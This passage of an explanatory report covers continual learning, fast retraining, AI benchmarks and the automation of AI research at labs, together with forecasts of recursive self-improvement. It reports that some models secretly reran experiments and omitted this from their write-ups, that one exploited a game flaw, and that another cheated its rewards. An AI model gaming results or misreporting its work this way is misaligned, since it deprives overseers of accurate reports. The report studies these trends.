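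Shorter retraining intervals help only with notes that can go into the shared weights. Suppose 80% of the bookkeeper's 10,000 daily tokens can go into the next version and the other 20% are private. If the developer retrains every 50 days, the notes fill the context on day 90. Daily retraining delays that to about day 245, but hourly retraining delays it only to day 250, because by then nearly all the notes are private. To last longer, the model has to compress its notes or use a longer context.

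Models also have to get better at writing notes, which requires guessing what a fresh copy won't know and how it will read the note. One proposal is to train this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, and another would use them on a new task. The reward would depend on both results and include a penalty for length. About 89% of the new tasks would be similar to the old one, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

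The alignment researcher Seth Herd agreed that AI might surpass people without "real" continual learning, but thought the essay made weight updates sound too hard. According to Herd, forgetting is a problem when a model has to learn many new skills at once, but anecdotally not when a firm fine-tunes its own copy on the skills it needs. Herd thought privacy was a bigger obstacle, since businesses can't let a developer train on all their internal work. As a compromise, a firm could fine-tune a local copy, remove the sensitive records and send the rest to the developer. The next general version would already have those skills, and the firm could train its copy on more specialised ones.

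The essay's author replied that private notes never have to leave the firm, and that developers can use their own practice tasks to teach models to use notes. That would keep the Harlow rule private. But a developer that never sees customers' corrections may not find out that its model overlooks standing agreements, which is the part of the lesson that other firms could use.

### How much useful knowledge is local

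Patel thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that a human colleague needs no special training project, and that the job contains a great many such tasks, which vary between labs and from day to day.

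Patel also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying for environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. But he accepts that teaching common tools once, for everyone, makes sense. Fast retraining would extend that approach to any skill that many workplaces share.

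The macrophage example is weaker than it was in 2025, because it depends on people having to build each training project. Pioneer Agent's repairs cost only a few dollars, so a lab could have an agent retrain a classifier whenever the lab changed how it prepared slides. The biologist would still have to label some slides, and many small tasks don't produce enough examples to train on.

Much local knowledge is also already written down. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* tests agents on 100 tasks in ten invented businesses, each at the end of a month. The agents must work with incomplete records and apply each company's own practices, and the best one scored 71.5%. Current models can therefore use much of what a firm has on file, although the test doesn't show whether they would do better the next month.

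Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested improvement over time. Their benchmark has 301 tasks in six sequences, on subjects such as database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build it, explains that each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by carrying information from one task to the next. The benchmark reports a gain from experience separately from the average reward, so that a strong model doesn't get credit for what it could already do. These were the top three of twelve systems in a July 2026 copy of the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*:

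| System | Average reward | Average gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, earlier tasks kept in context | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| GPT-5.4, earlier tasks kept in context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |

*An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* points out that simply keeping earlier work in the context beat dedicated memory products. This supports the view that frozen models can pick up local patterns, but it's less encouraging for written notes. An AI bookkeeper can't keep years of full records in its context, so it will eventually depend on the kind of summary that did worse here. The models in the table are also several releases old.

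Giving a frozen model more resources can even make it perform worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more and more tools, written skills and specialist helpers, and retests them on earlier tasks. In the worst case, its measure of how well agents maintained their performance on those tasks fell by 34.7%, although no weights had changed. An AI bookkeeper might therefore get worse at routine work as its firm keeps adding to its notes and tools.

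The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a broader argument for learning on the spot, and have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that needs constant updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

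Fast retraining on real use meets part of this objection. If a fact that matters to customers changes once a year on average, a model retrained every 50 days has a 13% chance of being out of date on it just before the next version comes out, compared with 0.3% for a model retrained daily. These figures assume that the developer can see the change and trains on data right up to the release. Training on real sessions, as Cursor does, also avoids the weakness of simulation that Sutton and Javed have in mind.

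Even with daily updates, a shared model would still have to keep track of every customer's circumstances, while an agent that learns in one place only has to keep track of that place. Notes can supply the missing facts and rules. It is less clear whether they can supply judgment, such as a sense of which of a firm's odd-looking bills are really mistakes.

### How many examples a skill needs

Nesov considers depth of skill more important than the source of the knowledge. He argues that pretraining gives models broad but shallow ability, while RLVR makes them very good at particular skills, which people still choose by hand. Continual learning would probably work about as well as learning from context at first. That would be enough for the Harlow rule, but no amount of reading in context turns a language model into one of the world's best chess players. On this view, the important test is whether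 AI can notice that it lacks a skill and set up its own RLVR to learn it.

Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing could cover about a billion tasks in three months. A gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months, which buys 300 trillion tokens at $10 per million. Sixteen attempts at a task, at 20,000 tokens each, use roughly 300,000 tokens. A billion tasks is around 3,700 times the 270,000 coding and search tasks that Xiaomi listed for one model. People could never write that many by hand, but DeepSeek's agents already build such tasks in bulk.

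Nesov expects RLVR to be much easier to run inside an AI company, while it trains the next version of a model, than after deployment. A deployed model would have to run the whole process by itself for one customer, with few examples, on a service where millions of people share the same weights. He therefore has more reason than most to think that fast retraining could do better than continual learning, since retraining can include RLVR and early forms of continual learning probably won't.

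Some evidence suggests that agents can set up training for a skill they lack. Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan gave coding agents three hours to build a system that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. According to Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours*, the system built by Claude Opus 4.7 won seven of eight trials against a perfect player when it moved first. The first player in Connect Four can always force a win, but only by making no move that gives up the advantage. None of the other three agents' systems won more than two of eight. The task was favourable because the method is well known and the rules of the game score every attempt. The system also learned the skill in a separate small network, so Claude itself got no better at Connect Four.

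Office skills are harder to score. In a discussion with Nesov, another commenter doubted that choosing the right lessons is a general skill, since someone who doesn't understand a field may not know what to practise. Nesov replied that learners can often pose a question before they can answer it. For example, a student working through a textbook turns points of confusion into exercises, and then understands enough to notice new ones. The commenter found this plausible but expected the computing power needed for training to limit it.

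The number of examples a model needs matters most for local skills. A reader's comment under Patel's essay suggests that an AI company with an automated pipeline could need, say, 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. If a person learns a skill from 50 cases at one a day, the company would need 50,000 cases. With 10,000 copies each handling one case a day, it would have enough in five days, ten times faster than the person. But if the skill is useful at only one firm, and only one copy handles those cases, collecting 50,000 would take 137 years. Retraining more often wouldn't shorten that wait. The model would have to learn from fewer examples, or software would have to generate realistic ones.

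The comment gives war as another exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel expects diminishing returns even for common jobs. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth might learn little that the others hadn't.

### Practice without retraining

One way to test Patel's and Byrnes's doubts about notes is to let a frozen model practise something unfamiliar. The research group Epoch AI does this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose the game because it's obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to play well. In the test, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening section ten times and can keep notes. Its score is the better of its last two playthroughs, out of a maximum of 21 objectives. To measure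 learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the score from separate runs in which the model gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best immediately.

The launch report, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), supported the sceptics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. In the game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. They also kept returning to the same few kinds of deck, although they could use 80% of their playthroughs to experiment.

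Even an expert's written advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This weakens the equivalence argument, because a bookkeeper with perfect notes could still lack the skill to use them. Epoch AI later found that a guide with more specific steps helped more.

The results changed within months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting when given ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two to three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, the latest analysis, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The human comparison is based on 13 people who finished a similar trial. Epoch AI measured their gains by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two, which it says may make human learning look somewhat larger.

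None of these models changed its weights during the test, so the improvement came from notes and context. Epoch AI also says that more capable models take better notes, as *When Memories Get Good* had predicted. Ordinary retraining is therefore improving models' ability to learn without retraining, which supports the equivalence argument more strongly than a high score alone would.

High scores can also come from exploiting a flaw in a game. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid most of the game's difficulties. Skill can also rise quickly from one release to the next. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models that could barely win Slay the Spire a few months earlier now win over 90%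 of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

EBR-bench still leaves doubt about whether agents keep learning over longer runs. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped in September because they added little over runs of ten. If that still holds for the newest models, the gains from keeping notes may come quickly and then level off, whereas people can take dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Generality Labs, an independent auditor, also found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in place. It thought the test's setup might be limiting the agents, so better software around the model could let them improve further.

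Other benchmarks test more closely whether lessons build on each other. The *Continual Learning Exam* does this for 89 professional roles. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL gives agents controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether they can combine what they learned from different tasks. A bookkeeper would need this ability to handle a Harlow bill that also falls under a later rule on foreign currency.

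### Whether new concepts can arise in the loop

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks people in this debate define continual learning too narrowly, because it involves more than keeping track of information. A 15-year-old who spends twenty years in a field develops new ways of thinking about it, and Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace that experience.

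In his main thought experiment, Byrnes imagines that developers train a language model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then put several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books or develop the subject further. A model passes its context through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The advanced ideas depend on the simpler ones, and he thinks there are too few layers to build all of them up from nothing. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to process those from scratch too. A student avoids this problem because her brain changes as she reads, so reading the first chapter makes the second easier.

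Byrnes's second argument is about imitation. Suppose a network learns to copy the moves of a program that teaches itself an Atari game over a million rounds, and developers then freeze the network's weights. Byrnes expects the network to reproduce play it has seen but not to keep discovering better strategies, because the original program does that by changing its weights. For the same reason, he thinks a model trained on human writing can imitate what a person knows today but not how that person would grow over years in a new field.

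Critics replied that a model can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and build on it, so it isn't limited to one pass through its layers. They added that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can easily use. They also doubted that AI research requires concepts as new as linear algebra once was, since much work remains to be done with the field's existing ideas. Byrnes said that nobody had run his experiment. EBR-bench doesn't settle the question either, because its unfamiliar rules are built from familiar ideas such as cards, damage and travel.

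Byrnes's argument counts mainly against notes. He accepts that a system that repeatedly trains its own weights on new material would count as real continual learning, so fast retraining could qualify under his definition. But he doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train themselves on them. When a commenter pointed to a system that made progress in mathematics, Byrnes answered that it relied on software to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed.

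If he is right that concepts have to be in the weights before a model can build on them, cycle time matters a lot. Suppose a new field has 20 layers of ideas, each depending on the one before, and each retraining cycle makes one layer familiar. The model would need 1,000 days to reach the last layer with a 50-day cycle, but only 20 with a daily cycle. Faster retraining works only if the pipeline can distinguish useful new ideas from plausible but empty ones. In mathematics and programming, software can do much of that checking. Testing a new theory of management might take years, and daily retraining on it would mostly teach the model to repeat it.

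### What this means for AI risk

Some people are reassured by the idea that AI won't become very dangerous while it can't learn on the job. How justified their reassurance is depends on the same three disagreements.

| Question | If fast retraining is enough | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| How much useful knowledge is local? | Most of it fits in notes, so models can take over jobs soon after they have the general skills | AI replaces workers slowly, but can still become dangerous through general skills |
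| How many examples does a skill need? | Models learn from few cases or create their own practice, so a new skill can spread to every copy within one cycle | Skills that are rare or hard to rehearse improve slowly |
| Can new concepts arise in the loop? | AI can open up new fields of research without a new learning method | Progress in new fields needs people or a different kind of AI, and could speed up suddenly if someone invents one |

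A model's lack of local knowledge gives the least protection against dangerous uses such as hacking. An AI that can't master one firm's accounts may still be an excellent hacker, because hacking skills work on many targets and models can practise them on simulated networks. It can usually keep what it needs to know about a particular network in notes. Patel's argument about workplaces is therefore a better reason to expect slow job losses than to expect safe models.

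Nesov draws a similar distinction. He thinks shallow continual learning could put people out of work and make the public take AI more seriously without bringing AI much closer to disempowering humanity. Automated RLVR worries him more, and companies can develop it during training, before customers notice any change. One commenter objected that even shallow learning would let agents work on much longer tasks. The gains on EBR-bench strengthen that objection, because long projects give a model time to practise.

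Byrnes's view is more reassuring for now, but he expects someone to invent a true continual learner eventually. If he is right, today's limits could disappear quickly, and years of experience with frozen models might be a poor guide to the systems that follow.

Safety testers already have to deal with learning after release. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it warned that a model that learns on the job could acquire dangerous abilities testers hadn't seen. A frozen model that improves by five objectives with practice at a board game might also get better at breaking into a network after ten tries. Tests of dangerous abilities should therefore let models practise and keep notes before the scored attempt.

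## How far the labs have automated the work, and when the cycle could close

Retraining a frontier model every day would be impractical if people had to build each task and approve each experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. An outside evaluator spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Shortly before the evaluator finished, Epoch AI gave agents a complete research project to do on their own, and they mostly failed.

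### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built it:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most specific level.
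3. Claude investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

The grades use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Anthropic describes such work as led by Claude.

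Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level of "collaboration", which Anthropic defines as "large chunks of work under close human direction" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). None of it had reached AL5.

Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it, so a mistaken view of its own work could affect both steps. The records probably miss decisions that people make in conversation or in their heads, and those may be the hardest to automate. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company, which would help with the first problem.

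The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research has become. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller because staff have to check what it does.

### OpenAI's research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

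*OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives more of OpenAI's figures. By mid-August, the company's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Until June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

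Running time measures effort, not results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full day. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or when to stop, made up a small share of the agents' output. The small share is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because canceling a project takes far fewer words than programming it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

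### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, had unusually close access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mainly for data analysis.

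METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the combined scores of all developers would be a poor guide to its progress. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

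*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Forecasters need that analysis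 most, because it would help show whether the acceleration can continue.

The assessment also shows how much a company's public and private statements can differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic still thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

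Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

AP (2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR estimated how fast the models' abilities were improving, not how long each retraining cycle took. A company could double that rate and keep a three-month cycle if its models improved twice as much in each one.

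### How much AI speeds up the researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If *c* is the yearly progress from computing power and *m* the progress from better methods, the total is *c* + *m*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, progress from methods has to rise to

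2(c + m) − c = c + 2m

If *c* and *m* start out equal, *m* has to triple. If *c* starts at half of *m*, *m* has to grow to 2.5 times its starting value.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. Cotra uses a two- to threefold increase in progress on methods, which would take four to nine times as much labour with the same compute. She then raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers have already found many of the easy improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

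The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and *c* and *m* start out equal, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast. That takes about 3.2 times the labour, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Code output is a rougher indicator. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that with such an increase, coding agents would at least double a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

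### Can AI do a whole research project?

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, models did post-training research without human researchers. According to Owen, Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with SDPO, the self-distillation method that human researchers published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access.

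Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier methods. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. A company using such agents would therefore have to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved.

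Besides lacking ideas, the models apparently had difficulty getting a known idea to work. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO during training, but they still got worse results than the original paper. So did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

InnovationEval compares models with one successful human project, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. A model that failed to match SDPO might have done better on another problem. Owen also notes that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

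*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a smaller part of research and got a more favourable result. In each of eight tasks, a model received a research problem, designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with less than half the experimental compute (an estimated 2.3-fold saving, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts.

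By this measure of efficiency, frontier models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Research ability could therefore appear to have either accelerated sharply or stayed on trend, depending on the measure chosen. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

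The results from Anthropic, METR and Epoch AI are compatible because they answer different questions.

| | Question | Who does the work | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | How much of today's work does AI lead? | Staff and Claude | 26% in August 2026 | How much faster the work goes |
| METR's assessment | How much faster are models improving? | Staff and Claude, with Anthropic's computing power | About twice as fast | What Claude could do alone |
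| InnovationEval | Can AI invent a training method by itself? | AI alone | At most 15% of the gain from a human method | How much AI helps human researchers |

A researcher with thirty agents could work several times as fast even if none of the agents could finish a project alone. So AI can greatly shorten the stages of the retraining cycle long before a company can leave the whole cycle to it.

### Whether retraining would slow a feedback loop

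If AI did all AI research, better models could find better methods, which would produce still better models. Training would slow this loop, because a new method helps only once a model has been trained with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how large the slowdown would be.

Forethought first treats each generation of models as research followed by training. Its best guess is that "software", meaning the efficiency of AI methods, has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, though the number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

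Suppose research takes 12 months and training takes three, for a total of 15. After five software doublings, research takes six months but training still takes three, so the total is nine. A company can then use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half as much computing, which cuts training to a month and a half and the total to 7.5 months, half the original. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed to double the pace from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If research would otherwise double its speed after one doubling, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger delay.

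This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also built a toy model of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all research while a training run still lasts 100 days. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. After the first training run, the company splits its computing evenly between developing better methods and continued training. In a version without retraining, all the computing goes into research and each improvement takes effect immediately.

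| Software doublings needed for research to go twice as fast | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The times show how long the model takes to reach infinite ability. Progress would run into some limit first, so the times are more useful for comparing the columns than for predicting dates. A 100-day initial run roughly triples the time, and a 30-day run roughly doubles it. The longer run causes a greater delay because the company has already put so much computing into the first model that early additions make little difference.

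Several assumptions could make these estimates too optimistic or too pessimistic. The model holds only if a company can shorten training by running more of it in parallel, but reinforcement learning steps have to run in order. It also assumes full automation from the start, which Anthropic's index had not found in any category by August. It leaves out cheaper inference and better post-training, which Forethought thinks could allow very fast progress without training a new model from scratch.

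Post-training probably matters more now than when Forethought published its note. A full post-training run can take less than three weeks, so if most improvements can be added to an existing base model, the delay should be smaller than in the 30-day column. But post-training may not be able to add everything a better base model would provide. Although pretraining uses a small share of the computing at Anthropic and OpenAI, it could still produce a large share of the improvement.

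### Forecasts and their reasons

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* that there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, within a year or two.

Clark's main reason is that most AI research is ordinary engineering, such as scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI was already good at much of this by spring 2026. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up the training code for a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Clark thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but might not need to.

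Some people expect automation sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's index and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the index's values of 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August gives similar results, reaching 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. But these percentages count work that Claude leads under supervision, and the 7% remaining in December could include the hardest decisions. Cotra points out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

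Lambert (2026) expects friction to weaken the feedback loop. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published that March, he argued that runaway improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He expects AI to become central to development but thinks that adding more agents will produce more repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

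One thing that slows automation is that agents do best when they optimise a single number, whereas leading researchers make many methods work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in good post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities. PostTrainBench tests one skill at a time, so it would not measure most of that difficulty. He also thinks AI research gets harder as systems become more complex.

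METR's later finding that the pace doubled in a year counts against a simple version of Lambert's forecast, in which the pace stays steady. His argument about friction could still hold, because the doubling could have come from automating the easier work, after which the tasks he describes would take up most of the time. METR's redacted evidence might show whether this is happening. Other experts have also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

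Three researchers discussed similar obstacles on Patel's podcast in September. Patel asked them what technical problem would most likely explain a world without vast numbers of superintelligent systems in 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Each was explaining how rapid progress could fail, not necessarily predicting that it would.

- Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might excel at anything people turn into a benchmark or training environment but fail to generalise to the real world, while continual learning stays unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.
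- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to poor judgment and models' limited ability to check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the weaker skills still hold the work back.
- Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, thought it depended on how far today's approach is from the best learning system that could run on a chip. If it is far off, millions of AI researchers might keep improving a method with a low ceiling.

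Patel's own best-known forecast is about human-level continual learning, which he guessed in December 2025 might take another five to ten years, or until roughly 2030 to 2035. He expected gradual progress, as with models' ability to learn from context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. The forecast predates the 2026 models that improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*. It could still come true even if Clark is right, because an AI might be able to build its successor before it can learn a job as a person does.

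### Three milestones that are easy to confuse

A forecast of full automation doesn't imply daily retraining. A company could automate every stage and still need three months to produce a new base model, or it could release an update every day by employing hundreds of people.

| Milestone | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Daily updates to a narrow product | Yes, at Cursor by September 2025 |
| Daily updates to a frontier model | No leading lab has reported it |
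| A cycle that needs no people | No |

Even at Cursor, people still designed the rewards and corrected them when the model learned to cheat.

A company could probably already make minor repairs to a frontier model daily, since it could train and test an adapter within a day. Teaching the model something substantial takes days even with every step automated, so a company could release such updates daily only by overlapping several runs. None of the forecasts above gives a date for daily updates of this kind. Their timing may depend less on AI's research ability than on whether the benefits justify the testing and the disruption to customers.

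Clark and Todd are forecasting a cycle that runs without people. Neither OpenAI's March 2028 goal of an automated researcher nor a score of 100% for AI-led work on Anthropic's index would meet that standard, because both involve human supervision. Pioneer Agent comes close for small models, but a person or another system must first mark the failures.

A cycle without people would also need a way to keep small errors from accumulating. Clark gives the example of an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. After 50 generations its accuracy has fallen to about 95%, and after 500 to about 61%. This assumes that nothing corrects the errors, though regular tests against a fixed reference version might help do so. 500 generations would take 125 years with a three-month cycle, but less than 17 months with a daily one.
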